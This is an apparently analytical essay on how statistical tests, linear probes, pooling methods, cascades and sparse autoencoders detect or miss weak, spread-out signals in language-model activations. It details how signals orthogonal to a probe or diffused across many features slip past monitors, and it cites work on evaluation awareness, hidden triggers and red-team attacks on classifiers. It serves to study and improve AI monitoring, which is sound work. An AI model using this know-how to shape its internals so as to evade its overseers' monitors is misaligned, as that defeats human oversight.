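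Spreading a signal therefore defeats thresholds that apply to one coordinate at a time, but it doesn't affect a projection onto the signal's known direction, which moves by 6.4 in each of the first four rows. To detect a shift 95% of the time at a 1% false alarm rate, the projection needs the shift to have a length of about 4.0. The max test needs 6.4 if the whole shift is in one unknown coordinate. The energy test needs 19.4, almost five times as much as the projection, because it uses no information about the direction.

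Partial knowledge of the true direction recovers much of the difference. If the chosen direction has a cosine similarity of c with the true one, the projection moves by 6.4c, so a similarity of 0.62 gives 95% detection. A tester can also project the data onto a list of candidate directions and apply the max test. With a million candidates, one of them correct, the alarm level rises to about 5.7, and the test still detects the shift of 6.4 about 75% of the time. Lengthening the list makes detection only slightly harder because the alarm level grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length.

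More tokens also help if their noise is independent. If every coordinate shifts by 0.1 at each of 80 tokens, the energy test statistic for all 80 activations together moves by about 4 standard deviations. If the shift also has the same direction at every token, averaging the activations first needs far fewer tokens. Averaging over nine tokens makes a shift of 0.1 as easy to detect as a shift of 0.3 at one token.

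### The detection boundary

Many signals lie between these extremes and shift some coordinates but not all. Building on results by the statistician Yuri Ingster, Donoho and Jin describe such signals with two parameters, β and r. The number of shifted coordinates is n^(1−β), so β = 1 means one coordinate and β = 1/2 means √n of them. Each shifts by the same amount, μ = √(2r ln n). The largest noise value is roughly √(2 ln n), so the shifts are smaller than this when r < 1.

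For β between 1/2 and 1, there is a sharp boundary as n grows. If r is below

- β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4,
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4,

then every test fails, including one that knows β and r. If r is above the boundary, higher criticism succeeds without knowing either of them. The boundary for the max test is (1 − √(1 − β))² over the whole range. This is higher than necessary when β is below 3/4, which means when the signal occupies between n^(1/4) and √n coordinates. For n = 4,096, that is between 8 and 64.

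The boundary comes from comparing two counts. If the threshold is √(2q ln n), noise alone pushes about n^(1−q) coordinates over it, ignoring factors that grow slowly. This number fluctuates by about its square root, n^((1−q)/2). For q above r, the shifted coordinates contribute about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) more. Higher criticism detects the signal if this contribution outgrows the fluctuation at some threshold, which requires

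(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)² > 0

for some q up to 1. When r is below 1/4, the left side is largest at q = 4r, and the condition becomes r > β − 1/2. The best threshold is then 2μ, twice the size of the shifts. Few shifted coordinates get that far, but noise values thin out even faster, so the surplus is easier to see there than at μ. When r is above 1/4, a threshold of 2μ would lie beyond the largest noise values. The best choice is then q = 1, which is roughly where the max test has its threshold anyway, so the two tests have the same boundary.

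In the range where only higher criticism works, the largest coordinate is usually noise. Arias-Castro and colleagues stress that the smallest p-values may then contain no information about the signal. An engineer who investigated an alarm by checking the most extreme neurons would mostly find neurons the signal had not affected.

These results hold in the limit of very large n, and 4,096 is too small for the advantage of higher criticism to appear. For 32 shifted coordinates, the formula gives a boundary shift of 1.18 for higher criticism and 1.45 for the max test. Even at a shift of 2, the expected surplus is at most about 1.5 standard deviations, but the modified version of higher criticism raises an alarm only at a score of about 4. The max test detects a signal with this shift 11% of the time, and the energy test detects it 18% of the time.

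Donoho and Jin warn that the necessary sample sizes can be enormous near the boundary. For β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, the expected surplus is 1.64 standard deviations with a million coordinates and 2.29 with ten billion, both below the approximate alarm level of 2.50. They demonstrated the modified version on a million coordinates, with 1,000 of them shifted by 2.04, and its scores with and without the signal clearly differed over 100 repetitions. On the same data, a max test with a 1% false alarm rate would detect the signal only about 11% of the time, compared with about 73% for an energy test.

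### When most of the coordinates shift

The energy test is the right choice when the signal occupies more than about √n coordinates. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that with k coordinates shifted by μ, every test fails in the limit if kμ²/√n shrinks to zero, and the energy test succeeds if that ratio grows without bound. Since kμ² is the squared length of the shift, the signal needs a length on the order of n^(1/4), which is 8 for n = 4,096, whether it occupies 100 coordinates or all of them.

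*Detection boundary in sparse regression* (Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen, 2010) expresses the whole boundary in terms of the signal's length. In the model used here, a signal in k coordinates needs a length of about √(k ln n), up to a constant, when k is well below √n. Beyond that, it needs a length of about n^(1/4), however large k is. Spreading a signal over more coordinates therefore makes it harder for the best test to detect only until k reaches about √n.

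The energy test adds up all the coordinates, so it is poor at detecting a shift in just one, which is the opposite of the max test's weakness. Among n coordinates, the shift must be about n^(1/4) for the energy test to detect it, but only about √(2 ln n) for the max test. For one activation of 4,096 numbers, these thresholds are 8 and 4.1. For the 131 million numbers that Llama-3-8B computes on a 1,000-token prompt, they are 107 and 6.1.

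Higher criticism can also work when most coordinates shift, provided they shift in the same direction. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) reports that it is optimal there too, in a model where all the shifts are equal and positive. If all 4,096 coordinates rise by 0.1, about 2,211 of them are positive instead of the expected 2,048, a surplus of 5.1 standard deviations. But a tester who knows the signs could use a projection that adds up the coordinates, and this sum rises by 6.4 standard deviations. If the signs are unknown and the test has to use sizes alone, the best expected surplus falls to 0.37 standard deviations, slightly less than the energy test's 0.45.

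### Shifts of unequal size

The case against the max test assumes that every affected coordinate shifts by the same amount. In *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, Cai and Wu (2012) allowed the shifts to vary in size and found that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. In *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, Li and Fithian (2020) proved that, under some regularity conditions, the max test does equally well whenever the signal occupies fewer than about √n coordinates and very large shifts are at least as common as under a bell curve. Arias-Castro and colleagues had already proved this for shifts that follow a bell curve.

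When shifts vary in size, a few are much larger than the typical one, and the max test needs only one of them. In the earlier example, 32 coordinates each shift by 2, and the max test detects the signal 11% of the time. If the shifts instead follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the expected sum of squares stays the same, but the max test's detection rate rises to 68%. The energy test's rate barely changes, at about 19%.

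If very large shifts are more common still, the modified version of higher criticism can fail completely, because it ignores the few p-values below 1/n that then contain the evidence. Li and Fithian confirmed this in simulations with 50,000 coordinates. When the signal was sparse and its sizes varied, the max test and the original higher criticism had similar power. When higher criticism beat the max test, the signal was usually dense enough for the energy test to beat both.

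They therefore suggest running the max test and the energy test together, each with half of the permitted false alarms. In their simulations with exponential tails, this combination matched or beat higher criticism at every level of sparsity. With 4,096 coordinates, it would detect the shift of 6.4 in one coordinate about 94% of the time, compared with 95% for the max test alone. It would detect a shift of 0.3 in every coordinate about 91% of the time, compared with 94% for the energy test alone. It would still rarely detect a shift of 0.1 in every coordinate.

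Variation in the size of the shifts barely helps the max test when the signal is dense and weak. A shift of length 6.4 along a random direction moves each of the 4,096 coordinates by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The largest is only about 0.4, and the alarm rate is again about 1.1%. Li and Fithian's result also doesn't help much when the shifts are equal in size. A limit on how far each coordinate may move, like the one Goodfellow and colleagues placed on each pixel, tends to make them equal.

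### Where real activations depart from the model

The model assumes independent coordinates, bell-curve noise and a known baseline, and real activations violate all three assumptions.

Correlated coordinates make the energy test less sensitive. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum of squares would be 6.5 times as large, and a shift of 0.3 in every coordinate would move the score by 0.6 standard deviations instead of 4. A monitor can estimate the correlations and remove them before computing the score, as anomaly detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance do.

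Higher criticism is even more sensitive to correlation. Li and Fithian warn that very slight correlations can give it far more false alarms than intended, whereas a max test with a threshold of α/n for each p-value keeps its false alarm rate within the intended limit under any pattern of correlation. In *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, Hall and Jin (2008) showed that when coordinates are arranged in a sequence with strong correlations between neighbours, higher criticism behaves as if the data consisted of large blocks with only one independent value in each. For example, if 4,096 coordinates moved together in blocks of 64, it would behave as if it had only 64 independent values.

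Strong correlation can also make a signal easier to find. When neighbouring coordinates have almost the same noise, subtracting one from the next removes most of that noise. Hall and Jin show that even a tiny shift is then detectable. The tester has to know how far the correlations extend.

*Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (Qiu, 2025) derives how higher criticism behaves on correlated noise, which makes it possible to calculate alarm levels. The results also cover some data that do not follow a bell curve, but on such data the test must skip the larger values of α, which slightly weakens it against moderately sparse signals. Qiu assumes that correlations fade with distance along a sequence. This is plausible for tokens, but the neurons in a layer have no natural order.

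The second assumption, that noise follows a bell curve, determines how a test converts readings into p-values. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues avoided this assumption in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) because activations in some layers can be highly skewed. They ranked each activation among the values that the same neuron produced on a reference set of normal sentences. With B reference sentences, the p-value is (1 + the number of reference values at least as large)/(1 + B). *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) uses the same kind of neuron-by-neuron baseline to detect generated images.

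A p-value calculated this way from B reference examples can't be smaller than 1/(1 + B). This limit matters little for higher criticism at moderate significance levels, and Rateike and colleagues searched only levels from 0.05 to 0.5. But a max test over 4,096 coordinates requires p-values of about 2.4 in a million, which take more than 400,000 reference examples to reach. An engineer could instead set a threshold on the largest standardised activation, which requires far fewer examples. The neurons that most often produce extreme values would then determine the threshold, and a large shift in a neuron with fewer extreme values could stay below it.

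In a rare test of higher criticism on a language model, Rateike and colleagues gave Meta's OPT (6.7 billion parameters, 4,096 neurons per layer) sets of 800 statements about cities, of which 10% were false. Their method searched for the group of statements and neurons that maximized the higher criticism score. Because activations for false statements could be unusually high or low, they searched in both directions and combined the results. At layer 20, 45% of the statements the method flagged were false, and it found 61% of all the false ones. A classifier trained on 1,739 false statements about other topics found 74% of the false ones, but 33% of the statements it flagged were false.

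At layer 24, the method's figures were 69% and 42%, but the 69% figure varied widely between samples. On BERT, an older and smaller model, only about 10% of the flagged statements were false, which is no better than flagging at random. The method looks for a pattern shared by many statements, so these results don't show how well it would judge a single reply. The researchers also didn't compare it with a max test or an energy test.

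A wrong baseline can be worse than either of these problems. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes that standard higher criticism requires the noise distribution to be known. In a genetics example from their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin compared 3,571 genes between two types of leukaemia and got a higher criticism score of 6.1. The probability of a score this high was about 5 in 100,000 under the theoretical noise distribution, but about 1 in 100 when they shuffled the data to remove any real difference and recalculated the scores.

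The energy test is especially sensitive to this kind of error. If a harmless but unfamiliar type of text raises the standard deviation of every coordinate by 4.4%, the sum of squares rises by about 9%, as much as it would if every coordinate shifted by 0.3. The energy test's false alarm rate then jumps from 1% to about 94%. The rate rises only to 2.6% for the max test and 1.3% for a projection.

Ingster and colleagues found a related limit in regression problems. Not knowing the noise level makes no difference if the signal occupies few enough coordinates, but a denser signal may have to be much larger to be detected. A test based on total energy cannot easily distinguish a weak signal in every coordinate from slightly stronger noise. A projection onto the right direction largely avoids this problem because the signal shifts the projection's average, while stronger noise only widens its spread.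 This requires the monitor's designers to have found that direction.

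## What does a probe catch, and what does it miss?

Engineers find a probe's direction from labelled examples. In the simplest method, they average the activations of harmful texts, average those of harmless texts, and subtract the second average from the first. More often they use logistic regression, which adjusts all the weights together until harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. Both methods usually give nearly every coordinate some weight, so a linear probe itself adds up many weak signals.

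### A sum of weak readings

A probe can learn a spread signal even when no single coordinate of the training data clearly shows it. Suppose, as before, that harmful texts shift each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.1 and that each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 texts of each kind, the measured shift in any one coordinate has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the shift itself. About 24% of the probe's weights have the wrong sign. The probe can still detect the signal because the random errors largely cancel across coordinates while the true shifts add up.

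| Training texts of each kind | Cosine similarity with the signal | Detection at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.27 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | over 99.9% |

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for directions that separate test prompts from real use, and builds each one from only 16 pairs of prompts. Pairing helps because subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two prompts share.

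A probe's weights are a poor guide to which coordinates contain the signal. Suppose the noise in each of two coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.9, and a signal adds 1 to the first coordinate and nothing to the second. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes most of the noise, which raises the signal from 1 standard deviation to 2.3. A well-trained probe therefore gives the second coordinate a large weight, even though the signal never changes it. In general, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the shift caused by the signal and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

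A change at right angles to the probe's direction doesn't affect its score, no matter how large the change is or how many coordinates it spans. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the probe's, so a change of length 50 in that direction typically moves the score by only about 0.8.

A probe loses much less of the signal when the angle between its direction and the signal's is moderate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on later versions of the models whose activations they were trained on. In four model families, the direction that represents harmfulness had rotated by up to 35°, but the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so a change along the new direction still moves the old probe's score 82% as much as an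 equal change along the old direction would.

A single direction may hold only part of what a model represents about a property. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) deleted one direction from the activations and measured how well examples with and without a concept remained separated. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, deleting the concept's direction removed 66.3% of the separation on average, while deleting a random direction removed almost nothing. The average excludes cases where the deletion did not reduce the separation, so the figure for all cases would be lower, and on average at least a third of the separation lay in other directions.

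### Small changes that do not line up

Rounding errors offer a natural test of small, unaligned changes. How a computer rounds depends on the number format and the batch size (how many texts the hardware processes at once), so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations from one run to the next. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested each probe under different formats and batch sizes.

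In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size typically moved activations by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length. When probes read the last token of a prompt, 0.076% of verdicts differed between two runs. In a 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0005 across all comparisons.

The probes were stable even though, as Khatri found, the noise tended to be larger in directions where activations already vary more, including some that probes use. The noise had no consistent direction, so it changed verdicts only when a score was already very close to the threshold, and about equally often each way.

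More verdicts changed once the model began to generate text. At the 20th generated token, 2.76% differed between runs, mostly because rounding had changed one of the model's word choices and the two runs then produced different text. The share of verdicts that changed was 12.9% where the text differed, compared with only 0.15% where it matched.

These results are consistent with small shifts that have random signs and mostly cancel, but they don't cover small shifts that line up with the probe. The tasks, judging whether film reviews were positive and recognising spam, were also easy. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they classify harder texts at low false alarm rates, which leaves smaller margins.

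### Must a probe respond to every cause of a behaviour?

By one argument, a well-placed probe cannot miss the cause of a behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply whenever its activation along some direction u exceeds 4. A probe along u measures the same quantity, so any change that pushes the activation past 4 also pushes the probe's score past 4, whether the change is in one neuron or four thousand. The probe would then detect any signal strong enough to cause the behaviour.

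The argument is valid, but it assumes that the behaviour depends on a single linear readout and that the probe matches it. A model may have several readouts for the same behaviour. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several independent directions that each affect whether a model refuses a request.

Suppose any of four perpendicular readouts can trigger a behaviour by reaching 4. If only one reaches 4, the score of a probe along their average direction rises by 2. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe detects this 37% of the time. Four separate probes, each with a 0.25% false alarm rate, would detect it 88% of the time, but engineers would first have to find all four directions.

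A probe can also be accurate without reading activations the way the model does when it produces its output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B raised a probe's score and which made the model's next token more likely. They then removed the features that did only one of these. For a toxicity probe, removing the features that raised only the score lowered its average from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the token changed it every time but moved the score by less than 1.

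The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features also changed the next token in 25% of cases. The method also overstates the separation because it excludes features that appear on both lists. Removing those shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next token in 38% of cases. In addition, the next word after a toxic quotation may have little to do with its toxicity. The experiment still shows that a probe can classify labelled text well while relying mostly on features that don't determine the output.

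Palit and colleagues also found that probes were most accurate at layers where a few strong features supplied most of the score. This pattern was clearest for toxicity and weaker for truthfulness, which they suggest is represented more broadly. Their tracing method is biased towards explanations with few features, so it may underestimate how widely the contributions are spread.

A linear probe can also miss nonlinear effects. Suppose a model misbehaves when two features have the same sign and behaves well when their signs differ. If each feature is positive half the time in both cases, every linear probe on these two features has an AUROC of 0.5. Multiplying the features separates the cases perfectly, and a nonlinear probe could learn to do this from examples.

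*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that even nonlinear probes fail if a model's trigger for bad behaviour works like a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones. A nonlinear probe can then memorise its training examples but does no better than guessing on new ones. This is a worst case, and nonlinear probes may still succeed with simpler triggers. This limit need not apply at a layer where the model has already computed whether the trigger is present and represents the answer as a feature.

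A probe can also learn the wrong direction from its training data. Suppose every harmful text in the training set contains a harmful request and has a sinister tone, and each property adds 2 to its own coordinate. The probe gives the two coordinates equal weight, so these texts score 2.8 on average and raise an alarm 69% of the time at a threshold of 2.33. A harmful request in a friendly tone and a harmless text in a sinister tone each score only 1.4 on average and raise an alarm 18% of the time.

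In practice, probes both miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was right on 98.8% of examples similar to its training data, but recognised only 7.5% and 11.9% of the harmful prompts in two other collections. When trained on different data, it scored 99.6% on similar examples but only 29.5% and 34.2% on the same two collections. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

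A probe can do poorly on new data or a new model even when the information is present. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between models whose activations have different coordinates by describing each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred shared example texts. On average, the moved probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. On one test of factual questions, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73, although probes trained directly on the same models did well.

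### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe gives each token a score, and the monitor has to combine these into one score for the text, a step called pooling. If s_j is the score of token j in a text of T tokens, the main methods are:

- **Mean pooling:** (1/T) Σ s_j, the average over all tokens.
- **Maximum pooling:** max_j s_j, the highest score of any token.
- **Rolling windows:** max_t (1/w) Σ s_j, where the sum runs over the w tokens ending at token t. This is the highest average over any w consecutive tokens.
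- **Attention pooling:** Σ a_j s_j, a weighted average with weights a_j = exp(q · x_j) / Σ_k exp(q · x_k). Here x_j is the activation of token j, and training chooses q, a second set of weights that determines which tokens count most.

To compare the first three methods, suppose a text has 10,000 tokens whose scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each method uses a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate.

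| Signal | Mean | Maximum | Rolling window of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on each of 10 consecutive tokens | 4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 on each of 10 consecutive tokens | 2% | 4% | over 95% |
| 0.2 on every token | over 99.9% | 3% | about 15% |

In the first row, the signal raises the mean by only 0.006, less than its standard error of 0.01. The maximum score detects it easily because the threshold for a single token is about 4.75. When the signal is 0.2 on every token, the mean rises by 20 standard errors, but the maximum score barely changes. A rolling window works best for a moderate signal on a run of neighbouring tokens, if the window is about as long as the run.

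The mean works in the last row largely because the noise is independent. Tokens in the same text share a topic, style and language, so their scores tend to move together. If every pair of token scores had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard error of the mean would rise from 0.01 to about 0.1. The same signal would then equal only 2 standard errors, and the monitor would detect it 37% of the time. Longer texts would hardly help, because this shared noise doesn't average out.

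Attention pooling can adapt to both kinds of signal, but its weights depend on the length of the text. Suppose 10 harmful tokens in a 1,000-token text receive half the total weight, so each counts 99 times as much as an ordinary token. In a 10,000-token text, the same 10 tokens would receive only 9% of the weight, and in a million-token text, 0.1%. A probe that has learned to find short harmful passages in short texts can therefore miss them in long ones.

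Some patterns across tokens affect none of these scores much. Suppose two coordinates normally vary independently from token to token, and a signal gives them a correlation of 0.2 without changing the average or variance of either. Mean pooling doesn't detect the signal, but the average product of the two coordinates rises from 0 to 0.2, which is again 20 standard errors over 10,000 independent tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes covariance pooling, which measures how coordinates vary together across tokens. 4,096 coordinates form more than 8 million pairs, so such a probe has much more to learn from its training data.

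The best pooling method depends on the task. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compared several for probes that look for security flaws in code. For all five models, the best was either the maximum or the highest average over 16 tokens, perhaps because a flaw often occupies only a few lines. Some researchers read only the last token, where the model may have gathered information from the whole text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, this worked for five models. For a sixth, the last-token probe was near chance in all but the first few layers, so the researchers also averaged over all the prompt's tokens.

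### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested pooling methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. They trained most probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and set the thresholds on short texts too. For the long tests, they inserted a harmful request into a large body of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

They also designed two kinds of probe for long prompts. Both first pass each activation through a small network, giving y_j for token j. MultiMax uses several sets of weights v_h, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each head:

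Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j).

The other design applies attention within rolling windows of 10 tokens. In each head, a window's score is Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, where v_j is now a token's score, a_j is its attention weight, and both sums run over the tokens in the window. The probe keeps the highest window score.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
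| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes missed most of the attacks, as expected from the dilution arithmetic. The methods based on a maximum raised too many false alarms, because a longer text gives noise more chances to produce a high score. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate on texts of 1,000 independent tokens would almost certainly raise a false alarm on a text of 900,000. The false alarm rates in practice were lower than that, but one MultiMax probe with 20 heads still flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

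Rolling windows gave a much better balance. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The differences among the best probes were not statistically significant, and no monitor was best on every test.

This evidence favours short windows only for detecting a brief harmful request in a long, harmless text. The researchers did not test long prompts in which every token carries a little evidence of harm. Their closest test used conversations that became harmful over several turns, but these ended with explicit requests and so also contained a concentrated signal. The mean probe missed 63% of these conversations, and the rolling-window probe missed 26%.

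Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques, including better pooling, do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of one set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Pairing a probe with a second classifier

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on every text and a more expensive one only on selected cases. In the Gemini study, the probe classified a text alone when its score was very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The paper reports the share of queries sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The uncertainty ranges for most settings overlap, so the saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

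A cascade can also make a probe more sensitive to weak signals, because the probe can pass suspicious traffic to a second classifier instead of blocking it. In the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, while the whole system flagged only 0.05%. If scores on ordinary traffic follow a bell curve, a probe that flags 5.5% has its threshold 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, while a probe working alone at 0.05% would need a threshold of 3.3. A signal that raises the score by 2 standard deviations would pass the lower threshold 66% of the time and the higher one 10% of the time.

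A signal at right angles to the probe's direction doesn't change the probe's score, so an exchange containing it would reach the second classifier only 5.5% of the time, no more often than ordinary traffic. The second classifier reads the text of the exchange, so it can confirm only problems that are recognisable there.

The researchers first tested a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in the WildChat dataset. They then ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to find weaknesses had tried to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse, which suggests that useful evidence is spread across layers, though the test doesn't show whether each layer's contribution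 was weak.

Training such a probe raises a labelling problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange but the probe has to score tokens as the model produces them. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless passage, after which only one becomes harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the conflicting labels would push the scores for the shared passage towards the middle. The researchers therefore weighted the error at token t by

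exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where z_t is the average score over the last 16 tokens. Training then concentrates on the places where the probe most strongly indicates harm. This weighting and the 16-token averaging each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

Both choices suit harmful passages longer than a few words but much shorter than the whole text. Averaging over 16 tokens reduces noise that is independent between tokens to a quarter, so a shift of 0.2 standard deviations on every token becomes 0.8. Averaging over 10,000 tokens would raise it to 20.

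The probe did almost as well as a classifier Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model. Averaging the scores of the two stopped many more attacks than either did alone. This combination also did better than combining the Haiku classifier with another language model, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the other model's were.

Suppose an attack raises each of two scores by 3 standard deviations, and the monitor allows a 0.1% false alarm rate. One score alone detects the attack 46% of the time. Averaging the two raises this to only 49% if their noise has a correlation of 0.9, but to 65% if the correlation is 0.5. A second monitor therefore adds more if its mistakes differ from the first monitor's, even if it is no more accurate.

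The 7,000 exchanges came from earlier tests of other defences, so the attackers had not adapted to this probe. The researchers also used the same data to choose the averaging weights and to measure the result, although equal weights did almost as well. People then attacked the finished system in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness but no method that obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions.

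Anthropic has since used the same design against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a language model trained as a classifier. Both scores determine whether the conversation is blocked. In one test of long hacking tasks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfectly robust.

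## What does a sparse autoencoder monitor throw away?

A linear probe adds up weak readings and then compares the total with a threshold. A sparse autoencoder instead applies a threshold to each feature first, and a monitor built on it reads only the features that pass. An effect made of many weak features can therefore disappear before the monitor computes a score.

### A threshold for every feature

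Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the encoder and the decoder as two formulas, where x is the activation, z is the code (the list of feature values) and x̂ is the rebuilt activation:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each row of W_enc measures the activation along one direction, b and c are learned constants, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The sparsity rule σ sets most entries of the code to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder keeps a value only if it exceeds that feature's threshold, while a TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values, whatever their size. The reconstruction error is x − x̂.

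The JumpReLU rule is a max test applied to features instead of neurons, because each reading has to exceed its threshold on its own. Suppose every threshold is 1 and an event adds 0.5 to each of 200 features that are otherwise absent. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the activation moves by √200 × 0.5, or about 7.1 times the threshold, but no feature passes. The code is all zeros, and the entire change ends up in the reconstruction error. The result is nearly the same if the directions overlap slightly, as in superposition. With typical overlaps of 1/64, interference changes each reading by only about 0.11.

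| Features sharing a change of length 7.07 | Strength of each | Features in the code | Length left in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 1.41 | 25 | 0 |
| 49 | 1.01 | 49 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.99 | 0 | 7.07 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0 | 7.07 |

A linear probe along the direction of the change would read 7.07 in every row.

The autoencoder discards weak features by design. A JumpReLU autoencoder minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty λ for every active feature. When features are perpendicular, including one lowers this total only if its squared strength exceeds λ. A threshold of 1 corresponds to λ = 1. Leaving out the 200 weak features adds 200 × 0.25 = 50 to the squared error, whereas including them adds 200 in penalties. Leaving out a single feature of strength 7.07 also adds 50, but including it adds only 1.

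A better encoder would therefore not recover the 200 features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and Camacho) attributes poor results on unfamiliar data to the encoder, which has to produce the code in a single pass. Searching for the best sparse code for each input separately improved those results considerably, even with the same dictionary. But the best sparse code for the weak change above is still all zeros. A dictionary with a feature for the combination would help. If the 200 features often shifted together in the training data, the autoencoder could learn one direction for all of them and record the change as a single strong feature. It is most likely to discard weak changes across combinations of features that the training data lacks.

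Under the TopK rule, how strong a feature must be to be kept depends on which other features are active. With k = 64, the rule drops all 200 weak features if the text already activates 64 stronger ones. If nothing else were active, the rule would keep 64 of the 200, and those 64 account for about a third of the squared length of the change.

Real readings also fluctuate, so a few weak features pass a fixed threshold. Suppose the noise in each reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of the threshold. In a dictionary of a million features, noise alone activates about 32, and the 200 weak shifts activate four or five more. If the noise is independent across features, the number it activates varies by about 6, so counting active features would not reveal the change.

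Research on activation plateaus suggests that weak features have some effect on the language model's output, so dropping them may do harm. If the formula that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted to pairs of directions also held for 200 features, a spread change of 7.1 thresholds would affect the output about as much as a concentrated change of 5, but the autoencoder would record only the concentrated change.

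### Can a monitor watch the error instead?

The code and the reconstruction error together contain everything in the activation, because the activation x is exactly the reconstruction x̂ plus the error. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when the error is unusually large. This would work well if the error were normally close to zero, but it is large on ordinary text, and its size varies with the text.

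Suppose the squared length of the error averages 900 on harmless text, with a standard deviation of 180. The 200 weak features add about 50, or 0.28 standard deviations. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor detects them 2% of the time. Detecting the event 95% of the time would require about 2,900 such features.

Engels and colleagues found that a weighted sum of an activation's entries predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length of the autoencoder's error. They studied autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. A monitor could use this prediction as its baseline, subtracting it from the actual squared length and watching only the remainder. In the example, this would raise detection from 2% to between 3% and 14%. These figures may be optimistic, because the signal also changes the activation used to make the prediction,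 so subtracting the prediction could remove part of the error that the signal added.

The error vector is harder to predict than its length. The best linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the vector's variance, depending on the autoencoder. An error that a fixed linear formula can predict is systematic, and Engels and colleagues infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. The reconstructions were also about 10% too short, but this doesn't fully explain why the error is predictable. If it did, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, and its cosine similarity with the activation was only about 0.5.

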